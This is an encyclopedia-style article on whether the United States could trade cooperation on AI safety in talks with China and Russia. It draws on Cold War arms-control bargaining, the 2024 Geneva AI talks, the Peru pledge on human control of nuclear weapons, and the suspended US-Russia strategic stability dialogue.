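# AI safety as a bargaining chip in US diplomacy with China and Russia

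## What it means to use AI safety as a bargaining chip

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It is a new subject in diplomacy. The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). By 2026 the two countries' presidents were discussing it at summits that also dealt with trade and Taiwan, where governments expect something in return for concessions.

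Could Washington get Beijing to ease its limits on rare earth exports, or Moscow to accept a new ceiling on missiles, by offering to cooperate on AI safety? Or would Washington instead have to cut a tariff or relax its rules on chip sales before China or Russia agreed to cooperate at all?

A bargaining chip is something that a state can give or withhold, and that it offers in return for a concession. The diplomatic use of the phrase comes from Cold War arms talks. *EQUALITY + BARGAINING CHIPS = ARMS RACE* (Hayes, 1974) used it in a narrower sense, to mean forces that a state develops, deploys or keeps to have something to trade.

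### Safeguard and the 1972 treaty

The standard example is Safeguard, an American system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon proposed it in early 1969, with twelve planned sites, to defend against an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack and to protect some of America's own intercontinental missiles. Even a defensive system gives a state that faces it a reason to build more missiles to get through it, and Soviet negotiators worried about Safeguard from the start.

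Moscow was meanwhile adding long-range missiles quickly, and Washington had stopped adding launchers. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger therefore had no missile build-up of their own to trade against the Soviet one, but they could trade Safeguard, the US anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviet Union wanted an agreement on ABMs alone, which would have let its missile programme continue, while the White House insisted on limiting defences only if offensive missiles were limited too.

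For this to work, Moscow had to believe that the Americans would build Safeguard, and Congress kept putting that in doubt. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over the funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. State Department officials warned in January 1970 that if the Russians thought Safeguard was unlikely to go ahead, their incentive to negotiate limits might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". That summer the administration told senators that their approval was necessary for the talks, and the Senate voted 53 to 45 against blocking a third and fourth site, according to *NIXON WINS* (1970), a news item in New Zealand's *The Press*.

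In private, some American officials saw little military case for the system. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) includes a declassified memorandum from January 1971 by two members of Kissinger's staff. They wrote that, on a worst-case estimate of the Soviet threat, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence at all. They still wanted the programme to continue because it was useful in the talks. That August, Kissinger told a member of the American delegation that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites", but that asking for them put pressure on the Soviets.

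In Moscow in May 1972, the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites (a 1974 protocol cut this to one), and a separate interim agreement that froze certain categories of offensive missiles for five years. The United States therefore got something for its bargaining chip, though it may have given up little in return. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the website that hosts them attributes to Kissinger's office, concede that Congress would never have paid for the full system, and that even the four-site version drew support mostly as a bargaining chip. Hayes thought the Soviets had given up little too, since by then Moscow seemed to want to test new missiles more than to add to the old ones.

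Hayes also warned that a bargaining chip can become hard to give up. It has to look like a real programme, so the state must spend money on it and defend it in public, which gives contractors, officers and politicians reasons to keep it. He blamed this momentum for the failure to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the United States tested and deployed during the talks. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*, a former participant in arms talks said that the Pentagon had presented nearly every strategic weapon of that decade as a chip, and that the ABM was the only one Washington traded away.

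Safeguard had value in the talks because Moscow feared it. A rival might instead welcome cooperation on AI safety, so offering it is closer to offering help than to agreeing to withdraw a threat.

### Linking issues and keeping them apart

Trading a defence for a limit on missiles kept the bargain within one subject. Most proposals about AI safety would involve issue linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Nixon practised it openly. In a letter of 4 February 1969, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he called the great issues "fundamentally interrelated", though he denied wanting to create artificial links between them. Garrity and Mahan recount that two years later Kissinger was ready to stall the four-power talks on Berlin's status, which he believed Moscow was anxious to finish, until the Soviets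 made concessions on missiles.

Linkage has a bad reputation because it often amounts to a strong state using its power in one area to get its way in another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, accepted that this explained most of the well-known cases, but described a second kind that works like ordinary exchange. Suppose that Beijing would dislike reporting its AI accidents but would gain a good deal from a lower tariff, and that Washington wants the reports and would lose little by lowering the tariff. Neither government would make its concession without the other's, but the trade would leave both better off.

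Compartmentalization, the opposite policy, means continuing talks on one issue whatever happens on others. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, proposed it to Russia in June 2023, when he offered to discuss nuclear arms control before the two countries had settled their other disputes. He cited the Cold War as a precedent, according to *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), from the Russian research institute PIR Center. Nixon and Kissinger, however, had linked issues during that period. Russian officials soon answered that such talks "cannot be isolated" from the wider political and military situation, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* reports. Compartmentalization requires both sides to agree, because either can link issues on its own.

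### What could change hands

"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean talking about safety, sharing knowledge of it, or accepting limits on one's own systems. How much a government gives up varies widely among these, so it helps to go through the possible items one at a time, starting with the smallest concession.

A government can agree to talk, as the United States and China did in Geneva in May 2024, when they held their first official talks devoted to AI. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between private experts Track 2. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). A government that agrees to Track 1 talks commits some officials' time and exposes itself to criticism at home.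 The risk of criticism is visible in Washington, where few policymakers have favoured formal talks with China on governing AI. Beijing worries that a conversation about safety will turn into a request for restraint.

In November 2024, in Peru, the United States and China made a political declaration that humans, never AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This human control commitment covers only nuclear use, not conventional weapons or AI development. If neither military hoped to automate that decision, neither gave anything up. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, calls the pledge sensible in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. But he doubts that it can serve as a model, because he sees no other military capability where the two governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. A human control commitment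 covering all military force would therefore be a much larger concession, especially for the military that expected more from automation.

Governments can also warn each other of incidents, which is the purpose of the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline did not limit either side's weapons, whereas the Limited Test Ban Treaty of the same year restricted nuclear testing. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi Jinping proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for all three powers at the first joint summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, in Shenzhen. Setting up such a line is easy.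 Using it is harder, because the state where the accident happened must admit that one of its systems went out of control and may reveal what that system can do.

Sharing test methods is a different kind of concession because it transfers knowledge. American experts might, for example, show Chinese developers how they check whether a model will help a user make a biological weapon. Chinese developers seem to have room to improve. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused such requests less reliably than American models did. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The side with the better methods gives more than it gets, and some of what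 it gives may help a competitor build better products. The loss would usually fall on the American companies that own the methods, rather than on the government that offers them.

The largest concession is a limit on development or use. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) discusses one example, a "pacing deal" to slow down work on the most capable models. Such a deal would delay products and military uses in both countries, but it would not affect them equally. The leader would give up the chance to pull further ahead, while the follower may be unable to catch up, and Salib expects China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently second. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, has said that China already rejected a slowdown, according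 to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

### Computer chips and warheads

Washington's main means of bargaining or pressing for any of these things is export controls, the American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train a leading AI model, and more to run it for customers. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He advocates tighter controls, which may bias his figures, but Chinese companies and officials have also called the controls the biggest constraint on their country's AI. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks stricter rules could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. Under the present rules, Chinese firms still buy the chips that Washington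 permits, rent others through cloud services, smuggle some through third countries, and manufacture their own with American tools. Even so, the controls fit the definition of a bargaining chip, because Washington can tighten or relax them on its own and Beijing badly wants them relaxed. Trump has held off on harsher restrictions, Kang writes, and has indicated that they could worsen relations. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American officials have begun to apply export controls to AI models as well as hardware.

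Russia matters here mainly because of its nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 warheads, and estimates for China exceed 600, according to Kang. If Russia did not join a pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions, the pledge would not cover one of the world's two largest arsenals. The gap in warheads also explains much of how Beijing treats any proposal for limits. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants China included in whatever replaces it. China has long replied that the other two must first cut their stockpiles substantially, since a freeze at present levels would leave each of them with roughly eight warheads for every Chinese one. The United States would also be asking for limits on AI while it is ahead.

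## How China answered American approaches on AI safety, 2022 to 2025

American officials had asked China for several of these things years before the 2026 summits. Beijing refused some requests, did not answer others, and agreed to two. In May 2024 Washington complained publicly that China had given no "substantive response" to three of its proposals, but these concerned missile launches, a crisis hotline and activity in space, not AI.

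### The Pentagon's two requests

The earliest known requests came from the Pentagon. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in 2022 that the Pentagon had twice asked the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for talks on reducing the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. His account appeared in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank he had since joined. He gave no dates, and the US government had not publicly confirmed the requests, so the account rests on one participant.

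The Pentagon worried that even if it made its own systems reliable, a failure in a Chinese one could start a war. In Allen's example, an AI early-warning system wrongly reports an American surprise attack, and China responds with what it believes is a counterattack. In March 2021, an official American commission on AI had recommended talks with the Chinese military about such dangers.

People in China had been calling for much the same thing. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, argued in the New York Times in 2020 that the two sides would need rules on AI, and Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's legislature, published similar appeals. Allen thought the PLA had little reason to act on them. The United States already published a good deal about how it tested its military AI and what rules it applied, so China could learn this without giving anything in return. Calling for dialogue also improved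 China's reputation abroad, even while its military refused to take part. If Allen was right, the United States had already given away most of what it could have offered for the information it wanted from China.

### Proposals and silence in 2023

In February 2023 the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that any government could endorse. China did not endorse it, though Singapore did. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state for arms control, explained in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) that Washington wanted governments to reach a common understanding of the risks first, and to write binding law only once they could check compliance. She contrasted this with the treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia had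 promoted for years, even though nobody had agreed on what counts as a weapon there.

China's absence from the declaration, which Washington had drafted, is weak evidence that it refused to cooperate. The State Department had addressed the text to every government, and China supported similar texts. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a school of international studies in Singapore, counts China and the United States among the supporters of the statements from two international summits, one on military AI in The Hague and one on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

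The proposals that did go unanswered date from 6 November 2023, when Stewart received Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for arms control, at the State Department for the first arms control consultations in several years. The Americans suggested three confidence-building measures: notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline, and finding ways to avoid dangerous misunderstandings in space. Stewart described launch notices as a minimal step and pointed out that China already had such an agreement with Russia.

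Sun's delegation brought no proposals to the meeting and, by Stewart's account, could not answer many of the American questions. On 15 May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that China had declined a second meeting and had not responded in substance to the first (Liang and Kuramitsu, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, 2024). People can mistake her complaint for one about AI.

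By then Beijing had made an offer of its own. In February 2024 Sun proposed that the nuclear powers agree not to use nuclear weapons first. Washington was also slow to respond, so each government was waiting for the other to answer the measures that suited it. Jenkins told the senators that the government would have to consider the proposal internally, and Stewart said that she had "a lot of questions" about how such a promise fitted with China's rapid build-up.

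### A public appeal for a nuclear pledge

In 2022 the United States committed to keeping humans, rather than AI, in control of nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," according to Asia Financial.

Dean had appealed to two governments through the press, and neither was obliged to answer. China did not publicly agree that spring. On the day of the appeal, the news site Semafor reported that China had declined further arms control talks, and Asia Financial combined the two stories in one article. Readers could easily conclude from this that Beijing had refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. In the week and a half after the appeal, however, Chinese diplomats were preparing to meet American officials in Geneva to talk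 about AI.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

That meeting resulted from the Woodside summit of November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside about wanting a channel for AI emergencies. In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the first talks within weeks.

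American officials lowered expectations before the Geneva talks. One told reporters that the talks would deal with risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would not aim at any particular result, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Officials also ruled out joint research, and one said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Those policies plainly included export controls, the subject Beijing cared about most, so Washington was willing to discuss safety only if the two were kept separate.

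Beijing announced a looser agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry said both governments had agreed to the agenda.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that the Americans would not discuss changing. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist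 Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces.

Both governments published summaries the next day. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that the White House did not explain what misuse it meant.

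The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, also described a professional and constructive exchange about AI's risks and how to govern them. The ministry wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, which could have reduced American influence over the rules. It said that China had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure on AI, and that both sides recognised the technology's risks and would carry out what their presidents had agreed. Global Times, the Communist Party's tabloid, blamed Washington for the lack of progress. Its article *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was undermining it.

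Four people who were at the meeting have since told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Center, in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), said that the Americans took their instructions seriously while the Chinese, though courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Center led one of the two delegations, and the newspaper did not name its four witnesses. Their accounts still agree with the Chinese ministry's own summary on the main point, that Beijing's delegates used a meeting on AI risk to protest against export controls.

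In the same week as the official talks in Geneva, American and Chinese specialists with close ties to their governments met in Thailand for an unofficial Track 2 dialogue that went deeper, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

### The statement in Peru

After Geneva the nuclear pledge looked unlikely. At a conference on 24 June 2024, Chhabra said that every country should agree to keep autonomous systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that China did not agree, and that its delegates had rejected such limits in Geneva. The newspaper quoted Chhabra directly on American policy but only paraphrased China's refusal, so the delegates may have rejected the principle or may only have declined to endorse it there. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, told the same conference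 that Beijing did not want to discuss the size of its arsenal but might discuss other nuclear matters, including AI.

Campbell's guess was right. Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was close to what Dean had asked for in May, but it was a joint statement rather than a declaration by China alone, and Russia was not part of it.

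Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate. He said the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and in this case also had Russia to consider. Moscow had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so by agreeing to it with Washington, Beijing would show that it differed from its partner. The pledge therefore had some diplomatic drawback for China, though it may have had no military one.

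Sullivan helped run this policy and has reason to present the result as important, but his dates are still useful. If the negotiation took more than a year, it began before mid-November 2023, so the two governments were already discussing the pledge when Dean made his public appeal and when Chhabra spoke of it in June. To outsiders, China seemed to have refused or not answered, but the negotiation was still under way.

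### The lapse of 2025

The Geneva talks never had a second round. According to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test of the meeting was whether the talks continued. Geneva failed that test, but Washington bears much of the responsibility for the lack of talks in 2025. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but that it "didn't seem particularly interested". He called its attitude to AI far more laissez-faire. The administration's AI plan of summer 2025 was subtitled "Winning the Race". *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the administration's policy as based on the idea that AI is a race America can and should win.

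Unofficial discussions between private experts partly made up for the lack of formal talks. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen since 2023, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. These discussions could spread knowledge of AI safety and lay groundwork for officials, but the participants could not commit any government to anything. Formal talks became a realistic possibility again only in the spring of 2026.

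### Why Beijing answered as it did

How much China would have had to reveal is a better guide to its answers than how much it would have had to concede. The PLA twice refused a conversation between the two militaries that would have restricted neither of them, whereas Xi accepted an actual limit on the use of AI. In that conversation, American officers would have asked how the PLA tests its AI systems and who approves them, and Allen says that Washington knew very little about either. Launch notices would have given the Pentagon advance word of Chinese missile activity. The sentence about human control revealed no information. The crisis hotline fits less well, since it would have revealed little in ordinary times and Beijing still ignored it.

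Allen argued that Chinese diplomats have trouble speaking for the armed forces because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party and the foreign ministry belongs to the government. This explains the contrast between China's statements at the United Nations and the PLA's refusals, and it may also explain some of the questions that Sun's delegation could not answer. It does less to explain why the launch proposal got no reply, since China had agreed on launch notices with Russia. The division ends with Xi, who leads both the party and the state. Washington obtained only one pledge about Chinese forces, and it came from Xi himself after a year of negotiation. Future requests about the Chinese military will probably have to reach him too.

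Taiwan is another possible reason. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions with Washington about a new round of arms control talks, and it blamed American arms sales to the island. Beijing was openly linking arms control to Taiwan. But the announcement came more than eight months after the Americans made their three proposals, two months after Jenkins complained about the silence, and at least a year and a half after the PLA's refusals. Anger over Taiwan may still have influenced those earlier decisions, because the arms sales were not new. It cannot have ruled out all cooperation, though, because four months after the suspension Xi agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons without an American promise to end the sales.

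A third account, which covers only the Geneva meeting, comes from Singer (2026). *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, says that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The official delegation lists only partly support this. China's delegation included its science ministry and the agencies that regulate its AI companies, while the American list named no scientific agency. However, the lists do not identify most of the individuals, and the choice of leaders fits Singer's description. Two technology officials led the American delegation, and a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting as part of its general relationship with Washington, in which export controls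 were a leading grievance.

China probably also cared about its reputation. Before the meeting, a Carnegie fellow said that Beijing wanted to be seen as "a responsible power", according to Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week*. China could gain that reputation by attending and speaking well, even if the talks led nowhere. Allen had described the same incentive two years earlier.

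The Economist, citing unnamed sources, has reported that China would not discuss AI safety in Geneva until the United States lifted its controls on semiconductors. If that is accurate, China was already using AI safety as a bargaining chip in 2024, and the United States declined the exchange.

The other evidence supports a weaker claim. Both governments said their delegates discussed risks and how to manage them, which would be odd if China had refused in advance to do so. The people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times remembered the Chinese delegates brushing American fears aside and changing the subject to export controls, but the newspaper does not report that the delegates set a condition. Center accuses the Chinese of seeking advantage, but he does not mention such a demand in his interview either. Singer comes closest to confirming The Economist's version. He writes that a "chips for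 safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was "rejected in 2024", but he does not say who proposed it or on what terms. Most of these accounts could be reconciled if the Chinese delegates talked about risk in general but withheld any serious commitment until Washington made concessions on chips.

American officials had announced before the Geneva talks that they would make no concessions in return for anything Beijing said there. Chhabra repeated this in June, when he said that the talks were not a place to negotiate "our technology protection measures". The two governments therefore had no chance to find out what China would promise on safety or what the United States might give in return.

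Events later in 2024 show that if China made cooperation on AI safety conditional on relief from American technology controls, it did not do so for every agreement. At the end of May, the Institute for China-America Studies predicted that the controls, which it called an "obsession", would be considerably wider and stricter by the end of the year, despite the cordial tone in Geneva (ICAS 2024). Xi agreed to the nuclear statement in November with the existing controls still in force. If Beijing had hoped the pledge would bring some relief, it got none before the Commerce Department added new restrictions on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment about two weeks later, on 2 December.

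## How the war in Ukraine ended the US-Russian talks that could have covered AI

Until February 2022 the United States had a regular official dialogue with Russia on the risk of nuclear war. It had never managed to set one up with China, despite trying for nearly a decade, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In March 2021 the commission recommended talks with the Chinese military, and in the same report it proposed that American and Russian officials discuss AI in their existing dialogue. The American and Russian governments met three times over the next ten months, but Washington suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

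### Three meetings and two working groups

The first Trump administration held several rounds of talks with Russia between September 2017 and August 2020, but the two countries failed to agree on extending New START, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks* recounts. That treaty, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Biden and Putin extended it for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. At a summit in Geneva on 16 June, they revived the talks as the Strategic Stability Dialogue, which was meant to prepare for later arms control and risk reduction measures.

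Delegations met on 28 July and 30 September 2021 and again in January 2022. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman led the American side at the first two meetings, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the Russian side. Ryabkov had proposed starting with a joint review of each other's security concerns, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*.

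At the September meeting, the United States and Russia set up two working groups. The Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control was expected to consider what should follow New START. The Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects had a vaguer title. *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (Bugos, 2021) suggested that it might deal with tactical nuclear weapons and long-range conventional weapons, such as hypersonic missiles.

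The two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. Bonnie Jenkins said that Washington wanted to keep New START's limits, limit new kinds of intercontinental weapons, and cover all nuclear warheads, including tactical ones. Russia wanted what it called "a new security equation", covering every weapon that affected strategic stability, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. That equation included American missile defences, which Washington had long refused to negotiate over.

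Moscow was already linking arms control to its demands in Europe before it invaded Ukraine. *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Tomero, 2021) reports that in December 2021 Ryabkov included a guarantee that NATO would not expand eastward among the "actions with strategic effects" that the dialogue should address. Days later he handed an American official two draft agreements, one with the United States and one with NATO, that combined limits on missiles with Russian demands for security guarantees. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Jake Sullivan said Washington was willing to negotiate on the basis of the first draft, while NATO officials rejected the second.

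### Whether AI was on the agenda

The NSCAI wanted American officials to use the dialogue to explain how an unsafe military AI system could escalate a conflict by accident, and to stress the need for rigorous testing. Each side would also say where it thought a conventional conflict might escalate quickly. The commission hoped these conversations would lead to a separate, permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures for AI-enabled weapons, which did not yet exist.

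The proposal was realistic, because American and Russian officials had recently discussed emerging technologies and space security in the earlier talks. The Congressional Research Service (2021) wrote in September that the agenda of the revived dialogue "could also include emerging technologies". Tomero, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy, wrote that December that the talks did cover such technologies. But her examples were space and cyber rather than AI, and she listed hypersonic weapons, cyberattacks and weapons that threaten satellites as the technological changes that most needed discussion. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, did call for arms control to include AI, but NATO was not a party to the dialogue.

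Officials may have mentioned AI in private. The public evidence shows only that Americans proposed it as a topic for the dialogue and that the dialogue was broad enough to include it.

Four retired American generals and four retired Russian generals went further in four private online Track 2 discussions in 2020 and 2021. They included a former commander of NATO's forces in Europe and a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile forces. *U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* (Ivanov, Stepanova et al., 2022) summarises the meetings. It advises against using AI to manage critical infrastructure, especially the command and control of nuclear weapons, because AI is unpredictable. It also calls weapons that can choose targets and fight without human intervention "utterly undesirable".

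Nataliya Stepanova, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote that overview and took sole responsibility for how she framed the ideas. The generals agreed on most subjects but still had to discuss others, including the regulation of new military technologies. Her text is evidence that people close to the Russian military could discuss keeping AI away from nuclear weapons without much difficulty, but it does not show that the government would have promised to do so.

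Even so, AI would probably have been a minor item in the official talks. Stepanova mentions a proposal to keep secondary issues out of them, and gives priority to an agreement to replace New START. In a survey at the end of 2021, most of the Russian experts questioned regarded space weapons, not AI, as the main factor affecting strategic stability. AI would also have had to compete for time with disputes over missile defence, tactical weapons and NATO. The war closed a forum where officials could have raised AI, but it did not interrupt any known negotiation about it.

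### Both governments link arms control to Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within two days the State Department announced it was suspending the dialogue. President Jimmy Carter had similarly shelved the SALT II arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In June Biden wrote that the United States had to keep engaging Russia on strategic stability while holding it accountable for the war. But Mallory Stewart, his assistant secretary for arms control, said it was hard to believe that Russia would take American diplomacy seriously given its behavior in Ukraine. She would consider talks if Moscow could somehow show good faith, as Bugos (2022) reports in *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*.

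If Washington meant the dialogue as a bargaining chip, it was a weak one. The American government wanted the talks too, so withholding them hurt both sides, and Putin's aims in Ukraine plainly mattered more to him than further talks in Geneva. Stewart also did not name a specific concession that would bring the Americans back, so the suspension looks more like a protest than an offer to trade.

Later in 2022 the United States narrowed its condition for resuming the wider dialogue on nuclear weapons to cooperation on those weapons, with no requirement about the war. *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* (Pifer, 2023) reports that American officials were prepared to resume the dialogue once New START was working normally. The two governments had stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces under the treaty in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in the summer of 2022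 Washington said it was ready to start again. Moscow delayed, arguing that inspections would favour the Americans and complaining that visa and travel restrictions would hamper its own inspectors.

The treaty's implementing commission was due to meet on 29 November 2022 to work out how inspections could resume. Russia called off the meeting the day before. Ryabkov cited "technical reasons" and insisted that the meeting was only postponed, but added that arms control was not "immune" from other events. A few days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that nobody could discuss strategic stability while ignoring what was happening in Ukraine. Washington had suspended a separate set of talks over the war nine months earlier, and Moscow was now using the war to hold up the talks on inspections.

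In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped supplying data on its strategic forces. Russian officials said they would still observe the treaty's numerical limits, but by January 2024 Ryabkov had added the condition that Washington take no further "destabilizing steps". The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2023, but said it could no longer verify this. The United States reported 1,419 warheads of its own.

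In June 2023 Sullivan offered to keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the offer "important and positive" three days later. In September the Americans sent a written proposal, and on 2 December the Russian foreign ministry rejected it in a note that the Arms Control Association obtained. The ministry called the idea of talks "completely inappropriate and absolutely untimely". It accused Washington of ignoring Russia's security concerns and of having no interest in a settlement in Ukraine that both sides could accept.

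Lavrov explained the refusal on 17 January 2024. He said his government saw no basis for new arms control measures, or even for "any discussion of strategic stability issues with the United States", amid "a 'hybrid war' waged by Washington against Russia". Lavrov ruled out the whole subject until relations changed, whereas China in the same period mostly turned down particular meetings or did not answer particular proposals.

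The next day Pranay Vaddi, the senior official for arms control at the National Security Council, complained that Russia had linked arms control to other political issues in a way nobody had since the Cold War. He had a point about Russia's refusal, because the United States was by then offering talks without preconditions and Russia had not sent a counterproposal. But his own government had suspended the dialogue over Ukraine less than two years earlier. Both governments had made talks about nuclear risk depend on the war, and neither got a visible concession, as Russia kept fighting and the United States kept supporting Ukraine.

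### Russian views on military AI and human control

Lavrov's refusal did not mention AI, so it is weak evidence of what Moscow thought of the subject. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023), by Nadibaidze and Miotto, compares how American and Russian officials talked about military AI, using American documents from 2014 to 2023 and Russian ones from 2017 to 2023. They found that officials in each country portrayed the other's AI as a threat and that these statements fed a cycle of misperception. They thought confidence-building measures might help break the cycle, but they did not expect it to ease after the invasion of Ukraine.

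Such distrust makes talks more useful but harder to arrange. An American officer who learned how the Russian military tests an AI targeting system might find it less dangerous than he feared, or might learn how to defeat it. Russia also has reason to be wary of restrictions because its military planners hope AI will help them narrow the gap with stronger rivals.

A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not require Russia to give up most of those uses. The NSCAI recommended in 2021 that the United States make such a pledge and press Russia and China to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify the pledges, but thought they could still be worth having. A government that fears its rival is building an automatic launch system may feel it has to build one too, even if it would prefer that nobody did. That pressure falls if each government believes the others have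 left launch decisions to people.

The commission also saw a limit to this reasoning, because some leaders might automate a launch if they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out the order, and a political pledge was unlikely to change their minds. This is a practical question for Russia, which has Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system Soviet engineers built so that the country could retaliate even if an attack had destroyed its leadership. Stepanova describes it as an automatic system for controlling nuclear weapons. She records that the Russian side in the Track 2 talks considered it safe from cyberattack and saw it as evidence of how secure their forces were.

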